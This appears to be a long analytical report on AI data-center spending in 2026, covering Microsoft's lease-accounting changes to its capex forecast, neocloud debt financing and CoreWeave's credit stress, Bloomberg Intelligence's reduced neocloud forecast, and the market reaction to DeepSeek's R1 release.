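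The percentage rose partly because the new lease accounting takes some buildings out of the total, but that change cannot explain the extra $17 billion spent on short-lived assets. Spending on these assets is therefore a better starting point than the headline figure for forecasting how much computing will be available in 2027.

### Microsoft's forecast from $190 billion to $170 billion

The reduction from $190 billion to $175 billion came from an assumption about how long buildings last. Under American accounting rules, a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. If Microsoft rents a data center for 15 years and assumes the building will last 15 years, the lease is a finance lease and its full value goes into capex.

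In July 2026 Microsoft began to assume that its data centers last 25 years, citing its operating history. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's assumed life. Unless the lease meets another of the tests, such as having rent that totals nearly the building's whole value, it becomes an operating lease and is not counted in capex. The change doesn't affect the rent Microsoft pays or the chips it installs.

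On the July call, Hood said that expectations for calendar 2026 were otherwise unchanged. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but $15 billion could easily have changed category between July and December. Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases that had not begun will start over seven fiscal years, or about $23 billion every six months if the pace is even. The value that goes into capex is somewhat lower than the total rent because accountants discount future payments.

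The second reduction is smaller and easier to trace. Microsoft's forecasts for the four quarters of 2026 added up roughly as follows, in billions of dollars:

July forecast: 31.9 + 41.0 + 50 + 52 = 175

October forecast: 31.9 + 41.0 + 45.2 + 52 = 170

Microsoft had forecast slightly more than $50 billion in capital spending for the third quarter. It spent about $5 billion less than that and cut its full-year forecast by the same amount, leaving its plan for the last quarter almost unchanged. If Microsoft had been trying to save money, it would probably have cut spending in the last quarter, which it could still control.

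Hood blamed the lower capital spending on late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. Renting computing is normally a running cost, but the delays probably affected capex because a long contract with a neocloud for particular chips can count as a finance lease, whose whole value enters capex when the chips become available. Hood expected the late capacity in the first half of 2027, when processors and more expensive memory would also make Microsoft's spending grow faster, according to *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

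By Microsoft's account, $15 billion of the $20 billion reduction in its forecast came from a change in definition and about $5 billion from delays. The delayed spending could still become a cut if Microsoft, which was reviewing its neocloud partners that autumn, refuses the late capacity altogether. That would lower its planned spending by $5 billion, or about 3% of the year's forecast. Higher capex in early 2027 would not rule out a cut, because other purchases could explain the increase, so the revenue that neoclouds report from Microsoft will be better evidence.

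None of this explains why Microsoft turned down the Texas expansion. The expansion was due to start in late 2027 and would have added little or nothing to capex in 2026, the year the forecast covers.

The new lease accounting will also make Microsoft's spending growth look slower in 2027, because it applied to only half of 2026 but will apply to all of 2027. Suppose that on the old definition Microsoft spent $185 billion in 2026 and $250 billion in 2027, a rise of 35%. If the change removes $15 billion from the first year and $30 billion from the second, Microsoft would report $170 billion and $220 billion, a rise of 29%. Journalists may well interpret some of that apparent slowdown as a loss of enthusiasm for AI.

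### Cash, commitments and plans for 2027

Capital spending reached a record of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, but growth varied widely by company. Spending rose by 118% at Amazon, 114% at Alphabet, 80% at Meta and 30% at Microsoft. Microsoft's growth was the lowest partly because of the late deliveries and the new treatment of leases. If half of the $15 billion reduction from the redefinition fell in that quarter, Microsoft's spending would have grown by about 50% under the old definition.

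The four companies are funding this spending with cash they used to keep. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow fell from $150.6 billion in the 12 months through June to $62.4 billion in the 12 months through September. Another fall of that size would make it negative. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion for the quarter, partly because of a European fine and a stock of chips that it plans to sell.

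Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow in the quarter, at $18.6 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. It expects free cash flow to stay positive through fiscal 2027, but Hood said it would also look for more outside financing when that seemed appropriate. Finance leases make free cash flow look higher because it excludes the value of the leased building and, normally, repayments of principal.

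Free cash flow falls when companies spend more, so a decline is not a sign that they are pulling back. A sudden recovery could mean either that AI revenue had arrived or that they had stopped buying. Free cash flow does show how much more companies can spend from the cash they generate. A company with plenty of spare cash can keep spending when bond investors are nervous, whereas Amazon has to borrow, use its reserves or slow down. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan".

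Purchase commitments are much stronger evidence about the years ahead than a forecast, because the company owes the money. Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments equals about four and a half years of capex at its 2026 pace, though this overstates how much it has promised to build, because the commitments also cover energy and inventory, some of which it will sell.

How firmly such contracts hold is less clear. In July, an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood answered that most of its spending goes on processors, which have short lead times, so the company could "just slow down". Microsoft could also delay buildings, or finish them and install the chips later. On this account, Microsoft can cut its largest expense fastest, so a real loss of demand could show up in capital spending within a few quarters.

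Hood had a strong incentive to reassure investors, and her answer applies better to one company than to the whole industry. During a shortage, a chip supplier can let a customer out of an order because another buyer is waiting. In a general slump, all the customers would want to cancel at once, and suppliers would hold them to their contracts. Companies might then have to accept chips they no longer wanted, which would keep the supply of computing growing for a while after demand had weakened.

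| Figure | When it changes | Whether the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording about next year | A year or more before the computing arrives | Freely |
| Purchase commitments and leases not yet begun | Months to years before | Only by agreement or at a cost |
| Forecast for the current year | Up to a year before | Freely, but most orders are already placed |
| Reported capex | Weeks or months before for chips, longer for buildings | No |
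| Free cash flow | When the company pays its bills | No, but a low figure limits later spending |

None of the four had given a capital-spending figure for 2027 by the end of October 2026. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly", as it had said in April, before the summer's worries about cheap Chinese models. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

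A trillion dollars would be about 37% more than the midpoint of the 2026 range. On the companies' own definitions, spending was on course to grow about 77% in 2026, from roughly $412 billion in 2025, so even this enthusiastic forecast implies that the growth rate would fall by about half. Phrases such as "increase significantly" could describe growth of 20% or 70%, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who expects AI progress to follow the growth of computing.

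### How informative guidance is

Economists have found that companies' investment plans are usually a good guide to what they later spend. In *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, Lamont (2000) found that the plans firms reported in a US government survey explained more than three quarters of the variation in the annual growth of total US investment, adjusted for inflation. The survey covered many firms, so individual errors tended to cancel out, and firms weren't answering it to impress shareholders. Guidance from four companies lacks both advantages, because they buy the same chips and present their plans to the same investors.

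Guidance can also change because of how investors receive it. Jayaraman and Wu (2020), in *Should I Stay or Should I Grow?*, studied American companies that published capex forecasts. Companies tended to spend more than they had forecast if their share price rose after the announcement, and less if it fell. They argue that managers disclose their plans partly to learn what investors think of them. If so, the plans are partly tentative, and a bad reception can cause the spending cut that investors feared.

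If hyperscalers behave this way, the fall in Alphabet's shares after its October results should make its 2027 budget smaller than it would otherwise have been. But after investors sold Meta's shares in April 2026, when it raised its forecast, the company raised the bottom of its range in both July and October. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and Alphabet's founders control most of Alphabet's, so both companies can disregard other shareholders more easily than most companies in such a study. A hostile reaction may matter more at Amazon and Microsoft, which have no controlling shareholder.

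The record since 2025 is too short to show how well guidance would predict a downturn, and it covers only a boom, in which first forecasts turned out too low and an unchanged forecast was usually followed by an increase. Meta's cutback after its metaverse spending is a better example of how guidance changes when spending falls. In October 2022, Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. It lowered the range several times over the following year, eventually to $27 billion to $29 billion, and spent about $28 billion.

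Those revisions began before 2023, so guidance gave investors an early warning of the fall. Meta first attributed them to a new data-center design. By July 2023 it was citing savings and late deliveries, and said that some of the spending would move into 2024. That turned out to be true, as its capex recovered in 2024. Meta's forecast fell by about 23% from the midpoint of the first range to the final figure. As of October 2026, the largest reduction that could have been a real cut at any of the four companies was Microsoft's, at 3%.

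## How neoclouds borrow and what their credit stress shows

Unlike the hyperscalers, neoclouds have to borrow most of what they spend, so their lenders largely decide how much they can build. Those lenders became nervous in the autumn of 2026. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer earns at its current price, rises when the price falls. By early December, some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded around 18%, compared with about 5% for similar US government bonds (Prior 2026, *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*). Yet CoreWeave had raised the prices it charges customers twice since July and reported far more demand than it could serve.

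### From a signed contract to a repaid loan

A neocloud usually signs a customer before it borrows, because lenders want to know who will pay the rent. In May 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged a $3.1 billion loan to equip data centers for two large customers already under contract. Neither customer had an investment-grade credit rating, the mark of a relatively safe borrower. The loan's interest rate was 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars.

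This was a delayed-draw term loan, which the borrower draws in stages. CoreWeave says this matches the funding to the equipment's deployment schedule and useful life. Customers start paying rent once their chips are running. The rent covers electricity, buildings and staff first, then interest and repayments. The May loan lasts about five and a half years, and CoreWeave keeps whatever the chips earn after that. Long before then, it will have signed other customers and taken out more loans. It may also refinance by replacing a loan with one that is cheaper or lasts longer.

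Other neoclouds use variations on this financing. Lambda's lenders release money only as each data hall switches on, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), and Nscale also uses advance payments from its customers. Google guarantees Fluidstack's building leases, so the landlords can borrow on the strength of Google's credit.

If a building is late, the neocloud collects no rent, though it may already owe money for chips. If a customer's contract ends before the loan does, the neocloud has to find another customer at the market price at that time. CoreWeave's lenders accepted this second risk in August 2026, when they agreed to lend it $2.6 billion for about five years. The customer contracts behind this loan end before the debt is due, unlike those behind earlier loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The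 lenders charged 5.5 percentage points above SOFR. The customers reportedly included Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, and CoreWeave said that short contracts could command higher prices (The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026)).

### Which lenders lose first

A secured loan gives the lender a claim on specific assets, here chips and customer contracts. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take them and collect the rent from customers. An unsecured bond gives its holder only the company's promise to pay. CoreWeave's subsidiaries have pledged many of its chips and contracts to secured lenders, so in a default, holders of its unsecured bonds would share what was left after those lenders were repaid.

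A convertible note is a bond that the holder can exchange for shares on preset terms. Investors accept low interest on it because they gain if the shares rise. CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of these notes in September 2026 at 2.875% interest. The low rate keeps its cash interest payments down, but existing shareholders will own less of the company if the holders convert.

The table shows prices per $100 owed for several of CoreWeave's debts in the week of October 19, as reported in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026). The prices for unsecured debt are the week's lows.

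| Debt | Interest rate when issued | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion secured loan, March 2026 | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | 98.50–99.50 |
| $3.1 billion secured loan, May 2026 | SOFR + 4.5 points | 99.00–99.50 |
| $2.6 billion secured loan, August 2026 | SOFR + 5.5 points | 97.75–98.75 |
| $2.75 billion unsecured notes due 2031 | 9.75% | 79.25 |
| $1.25 billion unsecured six-year notes | 9.625% | 77.50 |

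The unsecured notes had lost more than a fifth of their face value, and the secured loans about 1% to 2%. Lenders therefore still expected customers to honour their contracts, but doubted that CoreWeave would have enough left over to pay its other creditors.

Prices for credit-default swaps also implied a high risk of default. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if a company defaults on its debts. On October 15, the yearly fee for five years of protection on CoreWeave was nearly 1,100 basis points (11%) of the insured debt, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Insuring $10 million of debt therefore cost about $1.1 million a year. If creditors would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that fee implies a default probability of about 60% within five years. Investors probably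 expected a lower probability, because the fee also compensates sellers for bearing the risk.

When the price of CoreWeave's existing bonds falls, the company pays higher interest only on new borrowing. It has to borrow constantly because it spends several times its revenue on new equipment.

### CoreWeave from its share offering to December 2026

CoreWeave sold shares to the public in March 2025 at $40 each, below the range it had hoped for. The price then nearly tripled, according to JLL's *The rise of Neocloud in the AI landscape*. In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion at four percentage points above SOFR to supply OpenAI, and said it had raised over $25 billion in loans and shares in 18 months.

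Investors first had serious doubts in late 2025. In November CoreWeave lowered its forecast for the year's capital spending from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion because a developer was late with a building. In December the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, which had backed other Oracle projects, would not fund a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Lenders had reportedly asked for stricter terms as Oracle's debts grew. Oracle replied that the developer had chosen a different investor and that the project was on schedule.

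Both companies kept building. CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times that lowered forecast. Oracle announced in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shares and share-linked securities. Lenders' doubts made Oracle rely more on shareholders but did not cause a general fall in spending.

Borrowing was easy again by the spring of 2026. According to Converge Digest, CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan in March was the first investment-grade loan secured on AI chips, and lenders had no claim on the company's other assets if the loan defaulted. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta signed a $21 billion contract with CoreWeave in April, running from 2027 to 2032 and bringing Meta's total commitment to more than $35 billion, and that CoreWeave took on several kinds of debt within days.

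The spread on CoreWeave's secured loans then rose from 2.25 percentage points over SOFR in March to 5.5 in August. Part of that increase reflected weaker customers and shorter contracts rather than a change in lenders' view of CoreWeave itself. The unsecured notes allow a cleaner comparison because the same bonds trade every day. Notes that CoreWeave sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, and its notes due in 2031 reached almost 16% a few days later.

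CoreWeave's debt kept growing, from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $41.6 billion in the third quarter. *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and net interest of $846 million, or 23% of revenue. The company's adjusted operating margin of 10% implies an operating profit of about $366 million, less than half of the interest bill. It could still pay the interest because much of its expense is depreciation, an accounting charge for equipment it has already bought, but it will eventually have to replace that equipment.

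In November CoreWeave's chief financial officer told analysts that the company would not sell unsecured debt "at current yields" and did not need to. *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other funding that the company announced on December 7. Jane Street would buy $3 billion of shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. CoreWeave had also arranged a $4.3 billion loan secured by customer contracts, raised about $650 million from share sales, and expected a new customer to pay more than $1.5 billion in advance.

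金融界's *前一笔投资已亏56%，华尔街量化巨头为何再砸30亿美元押注CoreWeave？* (2026) explains that the new money said to fund CoreWeave's contracts through 2027 covers only what the parent company must contribute. In November, management had put that amount at less than $5 billion. Capex is nearly $40 billion a year, so most of the cost has to come from other sources, including rent, customers' prepayments and loans to subsidiaries.

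Jane Street also effectively paid less for its shares than CoreWeave's description suggests. It paid $60 a share, 25% above the last closing price, but each share came with a warrant. Bawa (2026), in *What Jane Street Paid for Its CoreWeave Stake*, values the warrant at about $24, which leaves $36 for the share, a fifth below the market price that evening. A more cautious valuation of the warrant leaves $42 for the share. Jane Street is also an unusual investor because it is a CoreWeave customer and may want to keep its supplier in business. In April, it signed a $6 billion contract for CoreWeave's computing and bought $1 billion of its shares at $109 each.

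CoreWeave's shares fell another 5.65% that day to about $45, around 75% below their June 2025 peak and not far above the original offering price.

### Failed share offerings and a one-year loan

If issuing bonds costs too much, a neocloud can try to sell shares instead. CoreWeave could still raise money this way, though it was expensive. Several smaller companies found it harder.

Elice Group, a South Korean neocloud, received orders for almost 400 times the shares on offer and set its price at the top of the planned range. The shares then fell by more than 32% on their first day of trading. Burns notes that Elice had fixed the price on October 6, the day before a worldwide sell-off in AI shares, so some of the fall was due to bad timing. Even so, investors sold CoreWeave's bonds on the news, and a portfolio manager told Burns that every small development is seen as an early warning.

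Firmus Technologies, an Australian neocloud that rents chips to companies such as Meta and OpenAI, dropped its share offering within three days of starting to market it, blaming a lack of investor demand. Second Order by TKN reports that up to $550 million in advance payments for chips at Firmus's site in Batam, Indonesia, are due by December. If Firmus cannot find the money, its customers may get their computing late. DayOne, a data-center operator in Singapore, was also considering whether to delay or shrink its American share offering, according to DIGITIMES's *新加坡DayOne重新評估美國IPO 募資規模恐縮減* (2026).

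In October, Nebius took a 364-day, $3.5 billion bridge loan from Citi, meant to fund it until it can borrow for longer. The loan's interest margin rises every 90 days, which gives Nebius a strong reason to refinance quickly. Many investors in high-yield bonds were waiting for the US midterm elections to pass.

Nebius was otherwise financially stronger than CoreWeave. It had $7.43 billion in cash, against CoreWeave's $4.12 billion, and had sold $5.75 billion of convertible notes in August. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said prepayments on contracts signed in the third quarter more than covered the cost of the equipment for them. Nebius's one-year loan is therefore a better sign of how tight the market was than the trouble at Firmus, which had less to offer investors.

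### Whether rents could cover the extra interest

Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion and repays it in equal yearly sums over five years. If r is the interest rate, each payment is

$1 billion × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

The annual payment is $261 million at 9.6% interest and $305 million, or 17% more, at 16%. The payment rises by a smaller percentage than the interest rate because most of the total paid goes to repaying the original $1 billion.

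If the chips earn $350 million a year in rent, the neocloud has $89 million left for electricity, buildings and staff at the lower rate, but only $45 million at the higher one. Raising the rent by about 13% would make up the difference. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, a total of about 37%. Nebius's prices per chip-hour rose by more than 20% from the second quarter to the third. Customers signing new contracts in late 2026 were therefore paying enough to cover even very expensive debt, provided other costs had not risen as fast.

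Long contracts generally fix the price for existing customers, so a neocloud that still has to borrow for a contract it signed at last year's rents cannot pass the interest on. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* cites reports that renting out chips leaves a gross margin of 14% to 16% after labor, power and depreciation. At a 15% margin, annual rent of $350 million leaves about $52 million. Interest on the loan averages $61 million a year at 9.6% and $105 million at 16%, so the business would lose money at either rate. McKinsey's margin probably understates what new contracts earned after the price rises of 2026, but it helps explain why neoclouds depend heavily on cheap secured loans.

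Rents may also fall as chips age, which is the main danger in a loan that runs longer than its customer contracts. McKinsey expects the hourly price of a given chip to fall by at least half over five years. If rent started at $400 million a year and fell by $50 million each year, it would drop below the loan payment in the fourth year at 9.6% interest and in the third at 16%, before counting electricity.

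Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, thinks many neoclouds will be unable to refinance because the chips they pledged lose value faster than they repay the loans. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. But prices rose in 2026, and Oracle was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at a premium. CoreWeave will provide better evidence in 2027, when contracts for more than 130,000 of its chips end. Its management thinks renewing them could add nearly $4 billion a year.

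### Too little money or too few customers

In late 2026 neoclouds were raising prices and collecting payments in advance, which would be hard to do if they were losing customers. CoreWeave said qualified demand through the end of 2027 was ten times its available capacity, and it expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. Thoelcke (2026) found in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that analysts were trimming their spending forecasts while companies that rent out chips reported having customers lined up for years ahead.

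The tenfold figure could overstate demand, because a customer looking for chips may ask CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda for the same capacity, just as Amazon negotiates for several sites when it needs one. Prepayments are stronger evidence of demand because the customer hands over cash.

The price rises are good evidence too, though people disagree about their cause. Elon Musk wrote that rents were rising for large networked clusters and falling for smaller ones, which would suggest that demand came mainly from a few AI laboratories. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, replied that prices were rising everywhere because memory had become more expensive. If Feldman is right, the rise reflects higher costs as well as demand, though customers were still paying the higher prices.

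Lenders also had reasons for caution that had little to do with AI. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, and investors expected another rise in December. New American export rules, meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in places such as Southeast Asia, made it harder for neoclouds with Chinese customers to get loans, according to DIGITIMES's *中國客戶成放貸詛咒 雲端新勢力風光恐不再* (2026). EconoTimes cites an estimate by The Economist that companies across the AI supply chain had borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026 by mid-October. These borrowers included the biggest cloud companies, and a lender with limited room for AI debt would usually rather lend to Amazon than to CoreWeave.

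All this suggests that neoclouds were short of capital but had plenty of customers. However, a customer that prepays in November 2026 wants computing in 2027, while the buyer of an unsecured CoreWeave note due in 2031 is betting on what chips will earn after today's contracts end. The note's high yield may therefore include some doubt about later demand for AI.

It also reflects how much CoreWeave owes. The company had almost nine dollars of debt for each dollar of shareholders' equity. George Schultze, an investor in distressed debt, told Burns that this was "Exhibit One" for an overleveraged balance sheet, and with so much debt a company could fail because a few buildings were late, even if AI did very well. CoreWeave's revenue might also arrive too late. Gartner, a research firm, forecast in October that capex on AI data centers would far exceed the revenue from them through 2030 (Cooter,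 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

### Bloomberg Intelligence's smaller forecast

On December 7, 2026, Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, to $754.8 billion. It also cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%.

*新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) and *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (中财网, 2026) both state that $1.27 trillion was the old forecast for neocloud capital spending, though some reports treat it as the total amount cut. The new forecast of $754.8 billion is 40.6% lower, which matches the cut of about 40% in both titles. If $1.27 trillion had been the amount cut, the old forecast would have been over $2 trillion and the cut about 63%. The actual reduction is about $515 billion over four years, or $129 billion a year.

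Prior reports that the analysts blamed financing and permits and did not see weaker demand from end users. In 何's account, they were a little less clear about demand. One of them, Mandeep Singh, said that accelerating demand, early contracts for power and customers, and willing lenders had supported rapid expansion until the middle of 2026, but that nearly all of these conditions had since weakened. The two accounts are compatible, because demand could have stopped accelerating and still exceeded supply.

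Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined capex of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40% in 2027 but by less than 10% in 2028. This forecast matters more for AI timelines than the figure for neoclouds alone. If spending on computing had grown by 70% a year until the end of 2026, then grew by 40% in 2027 and 8% in 2028, the stock of computing would grow by about 58% in 2027 and 40% in 2028, again ignoring wear and improvements in chips. That would be a marked slowdown, down from 70% in 2026.

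However, this is one group's forecast, and the same analysts had previously expected far more spending. It also gives little independent evidence about lenders, because the analysts cut it partly because of the bond prices that had alarmed investors since October.

### Whether hyperscalers fill the gap

Investors seemed to think the strongest companies would gain from the neoclouds' trouble. On the day of the forecast, shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose 0.7% to 5.1%, while shares in CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Oracle fell. Feeley expects companies with investment-grade ratings and their own power to buy the weaker neoclouds' assets at a discount. The most valuable of these assets would be sites with a working electricity connection.

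A neocloud's bankruptcy would not necessarily shut down its chips. Secured lenders are repaid from rent, so they would want the data center to keep running under a new owner. The customer might hardly notice the change, as long as it kept paying, so existing computing is fairly safe. The greater risk is to data centers that neoclouds have promised but not yet built.

Hyperscalers would have to spend another $129 billion a year to replace all the spending that Bloomberg Intelligence removed from its neocloud forecast. That is about 18% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026. They can borrow much more cheaply than a neocloud, but their free cash flow had already fallen sharply, and a new owner would face the same queues for power.

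Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecasts for both Microsoft and Amazon, so it evidently does not expect either to fill the gap. Part of the 11% cut to Microsoft's forecast may double-count the neoclouds' cut, because Microsoft counts certain long contracts with neoclouds as its own capex. The analysts also expected stricter data-center policy after the midterms, which would limit hyperscalers as well.

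Goldman Sachs was more optimistic about CoreWeave and upgraded its shares on October 19, arguing that investors overestimated the company's future borrowing costs and underestimated what its computing would earn. Goldman was right that the 16% yield on old bonds was a poor guide to borrowing costs, because CoreWeave stopped selling such bonds and borrowed more cheaply from secured lenders. Whether its computing will earn enough depends on the renewals in 2027. Goldman is not neutral, because it helped arrange CoreWeave's July 2025 loan. CoreWeave's bonds rose briefly after the upgrade but fell to new lows the next day.

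### Whether the distress spreads

Credit stress at neoclouds could spread to other AI borrowers if lenders who lose money on some AI debt become wary of all of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and points to growing unease about Oracle and SoftBank as well as neoclouds. Monthly totals are erratic because a few huge deals can dominate them, but a fall of about 80% is hard to dismiss. An investment firm that held unsecured CoreWeave bonds in one of its index funds told Reuters that it was reassessing its exposure to AI infrastructure.

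If several neoclouds failed together and their creditors sold the chips, chip prices would fall, and other neoclouds' chips would be worth less as loan collateral. Nvidia would suffer too, since it sells chips to neoclouds and has invested in them, including $2 billion in CoreWeave in 2026, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). Guarantees can also pass losses to stronger companies. Google's support makes Fluidstack's leases safer for landlords because Google would have to pay if Fluidstack could not.

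Musk claimed in October that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centers, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. He was exaggerating, since CoreWeave borrowed $4.3 billion in December. He also had an interest in comparing neoclouds with SpaceX, having just pointed out that SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion for chips.

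The evidence so far favours a shakeout among neoclouds over a general credit crisis. The price of CoreWeave's investment-grade loan fell only about a point in October, and hyperscalers were still raising money. A general crisis would probably show up first in the prices of secured loans, because a large fall there would mean lenders had begun to doubt the neoclouds' customers.

Even a limited shakeout among neoclouds could affect the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson 2026). The two deals equal about 9% of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations. If either company cannot borrow enough to build on time, Anthropic may not owe the rent, but it will have to find the chips elsewhere during a shortage.

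## What share-price falls show: DeepSeek in 2025, Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Share prices react to news faster than leases, budgets or loans do, but they are the furthest removed from decisions to build. A neocloud has less money for chips when lenders turn it away, whereas no order is cancelled when one investor sells Nvidia shares to another. For a forecaster, a fall in AI shares is mainly evidence of what investors believe, and some of their worries have little to do with computing.

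### What goes into a share price

A share is worth what investors expect to receive from the company, reduced because the money comes later and may not come at all. If a company pays out all its profit and the profit grows at a steady rate, the price of a share is

P = E / (r − g)

where E is next year's profit per share, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the growth rate of profit. Suppose E is $5, r is 9% and g is 5%. The share is worth $125. If investors start to expect growth of only 4%, the price falls to $100. But it also falls to $100 if they still expect 5% growth and demand a 10% return, perhaps because government bonds pay more or because they have become nervous. Either way the share loses 20%, and only in the first case have investors changed their minds about the company's business.

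Profit also depends on margins. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If competition forced it to cut prices by a fifth, and it sold the same number of chips at the same cost, its gross profit would fall by about 27%. Its shares would probably fall sharply, but its customers could buy 25% more chips with the same money.

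Which companies' shares fall helps identify the cause. Higher interest rates hurt nearly all shares, so they cannot explain why Nvidia falls on a day when Meta rises. If investors think AI will need fewer chips, chip makers' shares should fall while those of companies that buy chips hold steady or rise. If investors think customers will want less AI, the chip buyers' shares should fall too. News of a strong competitor should mostly hurt its closest rivals.

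Lower share prices can also reduce spending directly, because some companies, such as Oracle, sell shares to pay for data centers. If Oracle's share price halves, it has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Microsoft, which had positive free cash flow that autumn, is much less exposed.

### DeepSeek's release and the fall a week later

DeepSeek, a laboratory affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, and it was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

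Share prices moved mainly between the close on Friday, January 24, and the close on Monday, January 27. Over that session, Nvidia fell by 17% and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell by 9.1%, while Amazon rose by 0.2% and Meta by 1.9%. These figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025).

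DeepSeek had published the cost figure that alarmed investors a month earlier, in its late December 2024 report on V3, the base model from which it built R1. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses of R1 to circulate. By early February DeepSeek's app topped Apple's charts in the United States, Britain and China. The date of a fall in share prices is therefore a poor guide to when the underlying news arrived.

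Investors reasoned roughly that since DeepSeek had trained a leading model for less than $6 million, other laboratories could do the same. They would then need far fewer chips, and the cloud companies' plans for data centers would be too large. The price changes fit this reasoning fairly well, since the chip makers lost the most and Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, gained. Alphabet, also a big buyer, fits less well. It fell by 4.2%, perhaps because it sells AI models that compete with DeepSeek's.

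### What the $5.576 million paid for

The $5.576 million estimate covered the computing for V3's training but not DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, partly through reinforcement learning, and the computing for that stage cost about $294,000, bringing the total to about $5.9 million. The $294,000 figure appeared only in September 2025, so it cannot have influenced investors in January.

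By comparison, Stanford University's AI Index estimated that training cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is 14 to 34 times as much as for V3. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the Stanford estimates also cover only computing. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year.

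Mercer and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London concluded that DeepSeek's V3 model was not a sudden breakthrough, at least in its architecture. They traced much of DeepSeek's efficiency to published methods. One is the mixture of experts, in which only some parts of a model process each token. Google had used it for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral used it in a model in January 2024.

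Others doubted DeepSeek's cost figure. SemiAnalysis questioned it in a January 31, 2025 report, *DeepSeek Debates*, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, believed DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some researchers found the cost plausible.

Wang's belief and DeepSeek's figure could both be right. DeepSeek had calculated the cost at a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. A laboratory with 50,000 chips could supply those hours in less than three days and use the chips for experiments for the rest of the year. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If the share was as small at DeepSeek, the cost of its final training run was a very poor guide to how many chips a leading laboratory needs.

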